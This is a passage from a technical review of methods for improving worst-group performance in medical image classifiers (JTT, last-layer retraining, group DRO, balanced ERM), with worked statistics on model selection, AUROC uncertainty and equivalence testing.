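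Just Train Twice (JTT), the simplest of these methods, comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It first trains an ERM model for a limited number of passes and collects the training images that this model misclassifies, called the error set $E$. It then trains a new model with extra weight $\lambda$ on those images:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

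In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, drains and pneumothorax usually occur together. If the first model predicts pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain, it misclassifies exactly the 200 images that don't fit this pattern.

| Group | X-rays | In the error set | Total weight with $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | No | 400 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | Yes | 400 |
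| No pneumothorax, drain | 100 | Yes | 400 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 400 | No | 400 |

Here JTT gives the same weights as balanced ERM without any drain labels. This result depends on both $\lambda$ and how long the first model trains. With $\lambda = 50$, each of the two small groups would have a weight of 5,000. If the first model trains too long, it memorises the exceptions and the error set is empty.

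Liu and colleagues compared JTT with other methods on four non-medical datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

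JTT probably beats CVaR DRO because its error set stays fixed. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% when they updated the set every 10 training passes, 72.1% when they updated it every 20, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

JTT also seems to work by balancing groups rather than by finding especially useful images. Replacing every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

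### When high loss means something else

CVaR DRO, JTT and adversarially reweighted learning assume that a high loss indicates a neglected group. GEORGE makes the same assumption when it uses group DRO to raise the weights of its high-loss clusters. But like group DRO, these methods also give more weight to mislabeled and unclear images.

Suppose 5% of the 800 X-rays that follow the drain pattern are mislabelled. Those 40 images appear to break the pattern, so they enter the error set and make up a sixth of it. If only 20 X-rays really broke the pattern and 5% of the other 980 were mislabelled, 49 of the 69 images in the error set would be mislabelled.

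Balancing by drain and recorded diagnosis has the same weakness, because a wrong label puts an image in the wrong group. But the two methods treat ambiguous images differently. If the first model misses a faint pneumothorax, JTT multiplies that image's weight by $\lambda$, while balanced ERM gives it the same weight as any other image in its group.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) found that the assumption failed on photographs of skin lesions. In the original data, bandages appeared only beside benign lesions. They added artificial bandages to 100 malignant cases, or 0.67% of the 15,038 training images.

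Only 1.05% to 2.75% of the images in JTT's error sets came from this small group. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set. JTT classified 55.0% of the bandaged malignant lesions correctly, no better than ERM's 55.6%.

Group labels did not fully solve the problem. Group DRO quickly reduced the training loss on the 100 bandaged cases, then gave more weight to the two groups without bandages. It gave the bandaged cases heavy weight only after Kumar and colleagues added the adjustment for group size.

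### Group labels for validation

A developer who uses JTT still needs group labels to choose the number of passes, $\lambda$ and the regularisation. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below those of an ERM model tuned for the worst group.

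*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* tested JTT, with a similar result. Without group labels for validation, JTT improved on ERM only for handwritten digits, not for chest X-rays. With those labels, it did about as well as methods that use group labels in training, but this again depended heavily on which groups the researchers chose. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that several newer methods also need group labels for validation.

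The validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 labelled photographs, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labelling a few hundred X-rays for drains takes much less work than labelling 100,000, but the developer still has to know to label drains.

### Retraining only the last layer

A developer who has some group labels can also train on them. Deep feature reweighting, introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, uses them to refit the last layer of an ERM network:

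1. Train the network with ordinary ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and run a separate, group-labelled set of images through the rest of the network to get their features.
3. Keep every image in the smallest group of that set, and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty that drives the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero.
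5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different samples and average the coefficients.

Step 3 is subsampling and step 4 is regularised ERM, so the method is a form of balanced ERM applied to the last layer. After step 1, the only setting to tune is the penalty strength. A developer with a fixed pretrained network skips step 1.

The method works when a network has learned the right features but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey, an ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

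Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are close to group DRO's, and on the first three datasets they are 3 to 6 points better than training the whole network on subsampled data. Part of the advantage on Waterbirds may come from extra data, because the validation set used for retraining has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56. Extra data can't explain the result on CelebA, where the validation set has far fewer blond men than the training set.

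Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ERM. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced data, it was 90% with group DRO and 91.1% with ERM. Results on the other datasets were similar, so most of group DRO's benefit seems to come from a better last layer.

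Hill and colleagues traced the benefit of last-layer retraining to better group balance. They also found that retraining the last layer on data with a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network with that balance. In an earlier paper, *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar balanced only the classes and still improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM. Hill and colleagues attribute much of this gain to a weak baseline, because resampling by class had damaged the ERM models on two of the datasets.

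Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the network has discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. However, earlier layers may not help with chest X-rays. Gupta and colleagues combined different layers of a fixed network and found no consistent relationship between the layers used and the gaps between patient groups. The early layers carried the least information about race but produced the largest gaps.

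### Pneumothorax with and without drains

Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layer of networks that detect pneumothorax in NIH X-rays. They calculated AUROC separately for pneumothorax patients with and without drains, using the same patients without pneumothorax as negatives both times, and reported the lower figure.

| First-stage training | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
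| ERM | 0.688 | 0.716 |
| Resampling by diagnosis | 0.713 | 0.725 |

These gains are much smaller than on Waterbirds. Resampling by diagnosis, which needs no drain labels, did almost as well as retraining the ERM network's last layer. Izmailov and colleagues could not run group DRO because the training images had no drain labels.

The retraining also used unbalanced data. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* notes that the NIH drain annotations cover only images with pneumothorax. Balanced retraining would also need images of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, and nobody had labelled those. Izmailov and colleagues got their best results by refitting the last layer on all the validation images without balancing them, so the experiment provides little evidence about balanced retraining.

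Kina and Petersen had drain labels for both sick and healthy patients in CheXpert, though a detector supplied most of them. They trained one network fully and used two pretrained medical networks, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, without changing their parameters. In the "usual pattern" column below, the patients with drains are exactly those with pneumothorax, and in the "reversed" column they are exactly those without it.

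| Network | Method | AUROC, usual pattern | AUROC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | ERM | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | ERM | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 0.731 | 0.630 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | ERM | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 0.747 | 0.689 |
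| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Last-layer retraining improved the reversed result for all three networks, but the fully trained network's result remained below chance. One reason may be a shortage of data. The validation set had 577 images, about a quarter of which broke the drain pattern, so a balanced subset could contain at most about 290 images.

Recalibration did better on the reversed test. It adjusts the scores of patients with and without drains separately, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. Suppose 75% of training patients with drains have pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. A score of 0.6 for a patient with a drain corresponds to odds of 1.5. Dividing by the group's starting odds of 3 gives odds of 0.5, so the score at a prevalence of 50% is 0.33. By the same calculation, a score of 0.4 for a patient without a drain becomes 0.67, so the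 patient without a drain now ranks higher.

This requires the hospital to know whether each new patient has a drain. It also leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, so it does not help a model pick out an untreated pneumothorax among patients without drains. Neither AUROC column shows this limitation, because both compare only patients with drains against patients without them.

The results are also imprecise. Each AUROC is based on 25 patients with pneumothorax and 25 without, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 when AUROC is near 0.7. Kina and Petersen did not test group DRO or balanced training of the whole network, so their results can't show which of those two methods works better.

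### Tests with hidden patient data

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the patient and acquisition data during training on three medical datasets. They tested several methods alone and with CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age and image quality from each image. CAPRA corrects these predictions using a small labelled set and passes them to the training method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, without and then with CAPRA.

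| Method | Retinal photographs | HAM10000 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on inferred groups | 51.5 → 69.9 | 20.5 → 33.2 | 48.1 → 61.4 |
| JTT | 60.3 → 73.2 | 27.6 → 41.0 | 61.5 → 66.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.7 → 70.4 | 26.8 → 28.0 | 77.7 → 74.5 |

Group DRO did worst on all three datasets when it used inferred groups, which fits the earlier evidence that it needs a good grouping. Predicted attributes helped it a lot. Last-layer retraining was the best of the three on CheXpert, but CAPRA made it worse there. The comparison doesn't include ordinary or balanced ERM, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods improves on them. In Zhang and colleagues' 2022 chest X-ray comparison, methods that need no group labels did not beat balanced ERM.

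A retrained last layer can be nonlinear. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray network with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. This reduced differences between demographic groups on CheXpert, where the network was trained, and on MIMIC-CXR. The evidence for race is weaker because the data had an uneven mix of positive and negative cases, particularly among Black patients.

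## Selecting models and telling a real difference from noise

Training with either objective produces many candidate models, because developers try several settings and save checkpoints along the way. They then choose one based on validation results. The selection rule can affect the worst-served group as much as the training objective does, and in small groups chance can matter more than either.

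### Three selection rules

Suppose a developer has trained four models with the same method but different settings. The validation AUROCs below are invented.

| Model | All patients | Under 60 | 60 and over | Distance to the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.780 | 0.040 |
| Q | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.810 | 0.018 |
| R | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.820 | 0.050 |
| S | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.060 |

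The usual rule is to take the best overall score, which means model P.

Another rule is to choose the model with the best worst-group score among those on the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. S is not on the front, because R does better for younger patients and equally well for older ones. Of the other three, R has the best worst-group score, so the rule selects it. The Pareto condition only breaks ties, because any model that keeps another off the front must have a worst-group score at least as high. AUROCs calculated to many decimal places rarely tie, so the rule nearly always gives the same result as taking the best worst-group score among all the candidates.

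The last rule picks the model closest to an ideal point, which is the best AUROC any candidate reached in each group (here 0.900 and 0.820). Model Q falls short by 0.015 and 0.010, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.015^2 + 0.010^2} = 0.018$, the smallest of the four. Zong and colleagues normalise the distances, which would not change the choice here.

For a diagnostic model, the worst-group rule fits the aim best, but R is only 0.010 better than Q for older patients and is 0.035 worse for younger patients. If the validation set has few older patients with the disease, the 0.010 difference could easily be due to chance, and Q would be the more sensible choice.

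### One training method, selected three ways

Zong and colleagues measured the effect of model selection alone by applying all three rules to plain ERM. They ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) in each of 18 combinations of dataset and patient attribute.

| Selection rule | Average rank on worst-group AUROC | Average rank on overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall score | 2.53 | 1.56 |
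| Smallest distance to the ideal point | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Best worst group | 1.49 | 2.29 |

Selecting models by worst-group performance gave significantly better worst-group AUROC than selecting by overall score. It ranked lower on overall AUROC, but that difference was not significant.

Most of the changes were small, which the ranks don't show. In two of the 18 rows, the published results for worst-group selection disagree with the paper's main results for what should be the same models. With the main results substituted in those rows, worst-group selection raised worst-group AUROC in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and the median change was a gain of about 0.004. It also lowered overall AUROC in 13 of the 18, and the median change was a loss of 0.0075. In the six chest X-ray comparisons, worst-group AUROC never changed by more than 0.005. All six changes larger than 0.02 (four gains and two losses)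 came from datasets with at most 550 images, where chance has the most influence.

Selection still matters a great deal when comparing methods. Suppose a new training method and a baseline both produce the same four models shown in the first table. If researchers select the new method's model by worst-group score and the baseline's by overall score, they will report worst-group AUROCs of 0.820 and 0.780, an apparent gain of 0.040 that comes entirely from the selection rule. The effect can be larger on non-medical benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA, where Liu and colleagues saw the worst-group accuracy of several methods fall sharply when they tuned for average accuracy.

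Readers often can't rule out that a reported difference between methods comes from how the models were selected. Zong and colleagues reviewed how 17 fairness papers selected their models. Five didn't specify a rule, and only three selected by worst-group performance. One reported the best test result for each measure, so its figures for different measures may come from different models.

### How noisy a small group is

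A test set is a sample of patients, and another sample would give a different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true AUROC, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positive cases both score above a random negative one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that a random positive case scores above two random negative ones. Good approximations are $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$.

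For a group with a true AUROC of 0.85, 20 positive cases and 200 negative ones:

1. $\theta^2 = 0.7225$, $Q_1 = 0.85/1.15 = 0.7391$ and $Q_2 = 1.445/1.85 = 0.7811$.
2. The three terms in the numerator are 0.13, 19 × 0.0166 = 0.32 and 199 × 0.0586 = 11.66, which add up to 12.10.
3. Dividing by 20 × 200 gives 0.0030, and the square root is 0.055.

A 95% confidence interval would therefore run from about 0.74 to 0.96. Nearly all of the numerator comes from the last term, which grows with the number of negative cases just as the denominator does. Extra negative cases therefore barely help, as the same formula shows for other group sizes:

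| Positive cases | Negative cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.054 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.017 |

MIMIC-CXR is a large dataset, but a 10% test split would contain only about 44 fracture-positive X-rays of Black patients. If the true AUROC were 0.85, the standard error would be about 0.037, and larger in practice because some of the X-rays come from the same patient.

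Differences between methods are usually much smaller than this. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) analysed papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Among classification papers, the median difference in accuracy between the best two methods was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images. They also estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers they could assess, and above 30% in 58%.

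For example, suppose two methods classify 85% and 84% of 500 images correctly, and both are right on 67%. The first alone is then right on 90 images and the second alone on 85. A lead of five among these 175 images is weak evidence that the first method is better, and the second has about a 35% chance of being at least as good. The 67% is Christodoulou and colleagues' median estimate of how often two methods are both right, taken from different network designs. Balanced ERM and group DRO usually train the same network, so they may agree more often. If both were right on 82% of the images, the first alone would be right on 15 and the second alone on 10, and the second's chance of being at least as good would fall to about 16%.

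The noise is worst in groups that combine several attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients that included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that 75% of groups based on one attribute had adequate statistical power, compared with 31% of groups combining two attributes and none combining three. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the confidence interval for balanced accuracy was 21 points wide for white patients and at least 67 points wide for every other group.

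### The worst of several groups and the best of many runs

Even if a model serves all groups equally well, one of them will have the lowest score by chance. If five groups all have a true AUROC of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.055, the lowest of the five measured values will average about 0.79. With ten groups, it will average about 0.77. Worst-group AUROC is therefore biased downwards. The bias is larger when there are more groups or the groups are smaller, and it is small if one group is clearly worse than the others. Worst-group AUROCs from papers that split their patients into different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable.

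The same noise makes selecting models by their worst-group performance less reliable. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning for worst-group loss improved it with 26,000 training examples but was unreliable with 260. It recommends tuning for overall loss when validation data are scarce. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, with four or more groups, selecting by the average accuracy of the three worst groups led to better worst-group test accuracy than selecting by the single worst. That experiment used subsampling on images with artificial style differences, so it's only indirect evidence for medical images, but averaging over a few groups should reduce noise there too.

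Picking the best of many runs has the opposite bias. Suppose 20 settings all give a true AUROC of 0.85 in the worst group, again with a standard error of 0.055. Their errors are correlated because the developer tests every model on the same validation patients. If the correlation is 0.8, the best of the 20 scores will average about 0.896. With 100 settings it will average about 0.912, so a method gains about 0.016 just from trying more settings.

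A separate test set removes this inflation, as long as nobody uses it to choose between models. Christodoulou and colleagues say repeated testing on the same test set is a major reason for false claims of improvement.

### A fair comparison

A developer comparing group DRO with balanced ERM should use the same model selection rule and tuning budget for both. Early stopping is part of model selection, so it should follow the same rule.

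Methods given the same number of runs can still be searched unequally well. Zong and colleagues allowed each method 20 runs per dataset and attribute. For ERM and resampling, those runs searched only the learning rate. For group DRO, they also had to cover the adjustment for group size and the weight decay, so the search was much sparser. The best learning rate for nearly every method was around 0.0001, which was at the bottom of the range allowed for group DRO but well inside the range for ERM. But ERM and resampling had no chance to benefit from stronger weight decay. A better design would search the shared settings over the same ranges for both methods, then give group DRO enough extra runs to search its own settings and give balanced ERM the same number of extra runs.

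The developer should also train each selected configuration with several random seeds, because the seed can determine which configuration looks better. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compared new selection rules with ordinary validation, using five seeds per task. Where a new rule led to a different configuration, the difference in performance changed sign between seeds in 10 of 12 tasks for one rule and 11 of 14 for another.

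All of a patient's images must be in the same split. MIMIC-CXR has almost six X-rays per patient, and a network trained on some of a patient's X-rays may classify that patient's other X-rays more accurately. Zong and colleagues kept patients separate in both chest X-ray datasets, but they list the number of patients in HAM10000 as unknown, so some of its patients may appear in both training and test data.

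Both methods should be tested on the same patients, because a hard case tends to lower both scores and so partly cancels out of the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to account for this. If both AUROCs have the same standard error and a correlation of $r$, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = SE\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

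For the group with 20 positive cases, this is 0.078 if $r$ is 0 and 0.035 if $r$ is 0.8. Pairing helps a lot, but a difference of 0.01 would still be far too small to detect.

A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without a formula and also works for worst-group AUROC:

1. Within each group, draw test patients at random with replacement until there are as many as before. Include all images of each patient, as often as that patient was drawn.
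2. Calculate every group's AUROC for both models on these patients, and find each model's lowest.
3. Subtract balanced ERM's lowest AUROC from group DRO's.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

If each method is trained with several seeds, each bootstrap repetition should also draw seeds at random, so that the interval reflects variation between training runs. The lowest-scoring group may differ between models or repetitions, so the difference within each group is worth reporting too. Bootstrapping cannot make up for having only a handful of positive cases in a group. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is software for medical imaging that estimates the uncertainty of group results and corrects for testing many groups at once.

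### Comparing methods across datasets

A bootstrap on one test set can't show whether a method is better in general. For that, researchers often use the Friedman test, followed by the Nemenyi test. Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, explains both. The methods are ranked on each dataset, and the Friedman test measures whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test identifies which pairs differ. With $k$ methods and $N$ datasets, two average ranks must be at least this far apart:

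$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

$q$ depends on $k$. For three methods at the 5% level it is 2.343, so with 18 comparisons the threshold is 2.343 × 0.333 = 0.78. In the selection experiment, the published ranks differ by 1.04 on worst-group AUROC, which is significant, and by 0.73 on overall AUROC, which is just below the threshold. When the ranks are recalculated from the published averages, with the two inconsistent rows replaced, both differences are 0.83, so by this test the loss in overall AUROC is as significant as the gain for the worst group. Worst-group selection probably does help the worst group, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so without lowering overall AUROC.

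The 18 comparisons also come from only nine datasets, while the test treats them as independent, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

The Nemenyi test has low power when there are many methods. With 11 methods, as in Zong and colleagues' main comparison, two average ranks must differ by about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 11 for the difference to be significant. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that the result for two methods can also depend on which others are in the study. In one example, method B is better than method A on about 86% of datasets, and three further methods are far better than both. Over 20 datasets, a sign test, which only counts wins, detects the difference between A and B 94% of the time, while the Nemenyi-type test detects it 4.6% of the time.

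A and B always take the bottom two places, so their average ranks can differ by at most 1. With five methods, the threshold for a significant difference is 0.98 even without a correction for multiple comparisons, so B has to beat A on all 20 datasets. If A and B were the only methods, 15 wins would be enough.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods directly, with either a sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also considers the relative sizes of the differences. This suits a developer who only wants to choose between group DRO and balanced ERM. To compare several methods with one baseline, Demšar advises testing only the pairs that include the baseline, because fewer comparisons need a less severe correction.

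### Showing that two methods are equivalent

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. By Hanley and McNeil's method for planning studies, a comparison using two separate sets of patients would need about 9,200 positive and 9,200 negative cases in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. Testing both training methods on the same patients reduces this number, but few patient groups come close to it.

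To claim that two methods perform equally well, a developer needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the developer chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The developer then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the methods are equivalent at the 5% level. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%. The table shows some possible results with a margin of 0.02.

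| 90% interval for group DRO minus balanced ERM | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.012 to 0.015 | Equivalent within the margin |
| −0.045 to 0.060 | Inconclusive |
| 0.003 to 0.014 | Group DRO is better, but by too little to matter |
| 0.025 to 0.070 | Group DRO is better by more than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would give "no significant difference" for both of the first two rows, but only the first row supports using the simpler method on the grounds that it performs as well.

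Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated how many training runs such a test needs. In an earlier experiment with two runs per method, the AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but the test could not establish equivalence within 0.01. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. The number depends on how much results vary between seeds, so a developer should first estimate that variation in a pilot study.

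More runs reduce only the noise from training. Knopov and Shvai point out that if every run uses the same test set, extra runs can't show whether the result would hold for other patients. For the group with 20 positive cases and a correlation of 0.8, the 90% interval extends 0.057 on each side of the measured difference, so no number of runs could establish that the two methods are equivalent within 0.02 for the wider patient population. An 80% chance of establishing this would require about 520 positive cases in that group, with ten negative cases for each, even if the methods were exactly equal and training added no noise.

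## What direct comparisons on medical images have found

Several research teams have trained both group DRO and a balanced baseline on the same medical images. In the best-known comparison, a 2022 chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, no method beat balanced ERM. There is fairly good evidence that group DRO and balanced ERM perform equally well when groups are based on a patient attribute alone. There is little evidence that balanced ERM beats ordinary ERM, and the data don't establish that no method beats ordinary ERM.

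### Chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to recognise normal X-rays ("No Finding"), pneumothorax and fractures. They grouped patients by race, sex or age, giving 18 combinations of dataset, target and attribute. They compared balanced ERM with ordinary ERM, a separate model for each group, four methods that aim for equal error rates, and three worst-group methods (group DRO, JTT and adversarially reweighted learning).

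All the models used DenseNet-121, which was already several years old. The researchers set aside a sixth of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into five parts. For each combination of settings, they trained five models, each time using a different part for early stopping and model selection. They kept the settings with the highest average worst-group AUROC. Every method followed this rule, so different selection rules can't explain the result.

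To measure uncertainty, they calculated how far each method differed from balanced ERM across 250 bootstrap samples of the test images and the five models. For "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, no method was significantly better than balanced ERM on any measure. Results were similar for the other targets and for CheXpert. JTT and adversarially reweighted learning seemed to make models worse, with less accurate probabilities.

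One of those measures was cross-entropy, so the result isn't only due to group DRO improving the loss while the researchers measured AUROC. However, they selected models by AUROC, so they may have passed over some with a lower worst-group loss. They also tried three step sizes for group DRO and only one setting for balanced ERM, which gave group DRO more chances to do well.

The paper shows its intervals in charts, but Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a rough estimate of their width, and so of how large a difference the study could have missed. The table assumes a true AUROC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' estimates.

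| Group and target in the MIMIC-CXR test set | Positive cases | Negative cases | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80, "No Finding" | 1,937 | 6,538 | ±0.008 |
| Black patients, fracture | 73 | 9,740 | ±0.039 |

For "No Finding", the test would probably have detected a worst-group advantage of 0.02, and a much larger true advantage is unlikely. For fractures in Black patients, the test could have missed group DRO being better or worse by 0.03.

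The real intervals should be somewhat wider than these, because the five models also differ from one another and some images come from the same patient. The bootstrap resampled images rather than patients, which probably made the published intervals too narrow. Intervals that are too narrow make false discoveries more likely, and the researchers still found no improvement over balanced ERM. But such intervals would also make the evidence that two methods perform alike look stronger than it is.

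These results are for groups defined by race, sex or age alone, so they provide little evidence about which method would work better when there is a strong spurious correlation.

### A benchmark of ten datasets

Zong and colleagues compared eleven methods on a wider range of images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images, CT and brain MRI. They trained over 7,000 models using a small network called ResNet-18, with three random seeds for each experiment. In this comparison, they selected every method's models by worst-group AUROC.

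Again, no method was significantly better than ERM. ERM's average rank on worst-group AUROC across the comparisons was 5.12 out of 11, compared with 5.69 for group DRO and 6.13 for resampling by patient group. The difference of 0.44 between group DRO and resampling was well below the roughly 3.6 needed for significance.

The ranks hide how large the differences were. The table shows worst-group AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k.

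| Dataset | Attribute | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.850 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.849 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age | 0.811 | 0.710 | 0.786 |
| CheXpert | Sex | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.862 |
| CheXpert | Race | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.860 |
| CheXpert | Age | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.799 |
| HAM10000 | Sex | 0.831 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| HAM10000 | Age | 0.775 | 0.827 | 0.800 |
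| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type | 0.907 | 0.883 | 0.900 |

Across all 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, group DRO beat resampling 11 times, with a median advantage of 0.011. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.48, so a split at least this uneven would be common if the two methods were equally good.

The table's low AUROCs for resampling by age in the chest X-ray data, 0.612 and 0.710, look suspicious. When Zong and colleagues tested the resampled models on X-rays from the other hospital, the worst age group had higher AUROCs, 0.751 and 0.773, although models seldom do better at an unfamiliar hospital. The two evaluations may have divided patients into age bands differently, which could explain the discrepancy. Without these two rows, average ranks recalculated from the published results are 6.2 for resampling and 6.1 for group DRO.

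The other four chest X-ray rows are the most precise, and resampling did slightly better than group DRO in all of them. On MIMIC-CXR its lead was about 0.004, with a 90% interval of about ±0.003 by the same rough calculation as before. This is good evidence that the methods are equivalent there within a margin of 0.02, at least for these trained models. On CheXpert the lead was 0.013 by sex and 0.017 by race, with an interval of about ±0.008, so group DRO may really have done worse. Poorer tuning is a plausible reason, since the search covered only relatively high learning rates for group DRO.

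The small datasets are much less informative. On brain scans from an Alzheimer's disease study, group DRO's worst-group AUROC was 0.727 when the groups were based on age, compared with 0.908 for resampling. With groups based on sex, group DRO did better, at 0.907 compared with 0.885. The dataset had 550 scans, with only about 110 for testing, so each result could change a lot with a different split.

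Zong and colleagues also tested models on data from another source, using chest X-rays from the other hospital and brain scans from a stronger MRI machine. ERM's average rank on worst-group AUROC was 3.88, resampling's was 5.5 and group DRO's was 8.25. Group DRO trailed resampling in six of the eight comparisons, usually by about 0.01 on the chest X-rays. The largest gap was on the brain scans with patients grouped by age, where group DRO scored 0.825 and resampling scored 0.890. None of these differences in rank is statistically significant, because with only eight comparisons and eleven methods, two average ranks must differ by more than 5.

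### Skin images with better-tuned models

The researchers in these two studies may have tuned their models too little. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used over 10,000 GPU hours on a comparison that includes two medical datasets. They tuned the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and method-specific settings separately for each method on each dataset. For ERM, the optimiser and pretrained network mattered most, while network depth, batch size and weight decay had smaller or less consistent effects.

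They divided HAM10000 into patients under 60 and those 60 or older, and Fitzpatrick17k into lighter and darker skin. The table shows average AUROC over five runs.

| Method | HAM10000, worst group | HAM10000, overall | Fitzpatrick17k, worst group | Fitzpatrick17k, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.897 |
| Resampling | 0.848 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Group DRO | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.901 | 0.907 |
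| Last-layer retraining | 0.825 | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.900 |

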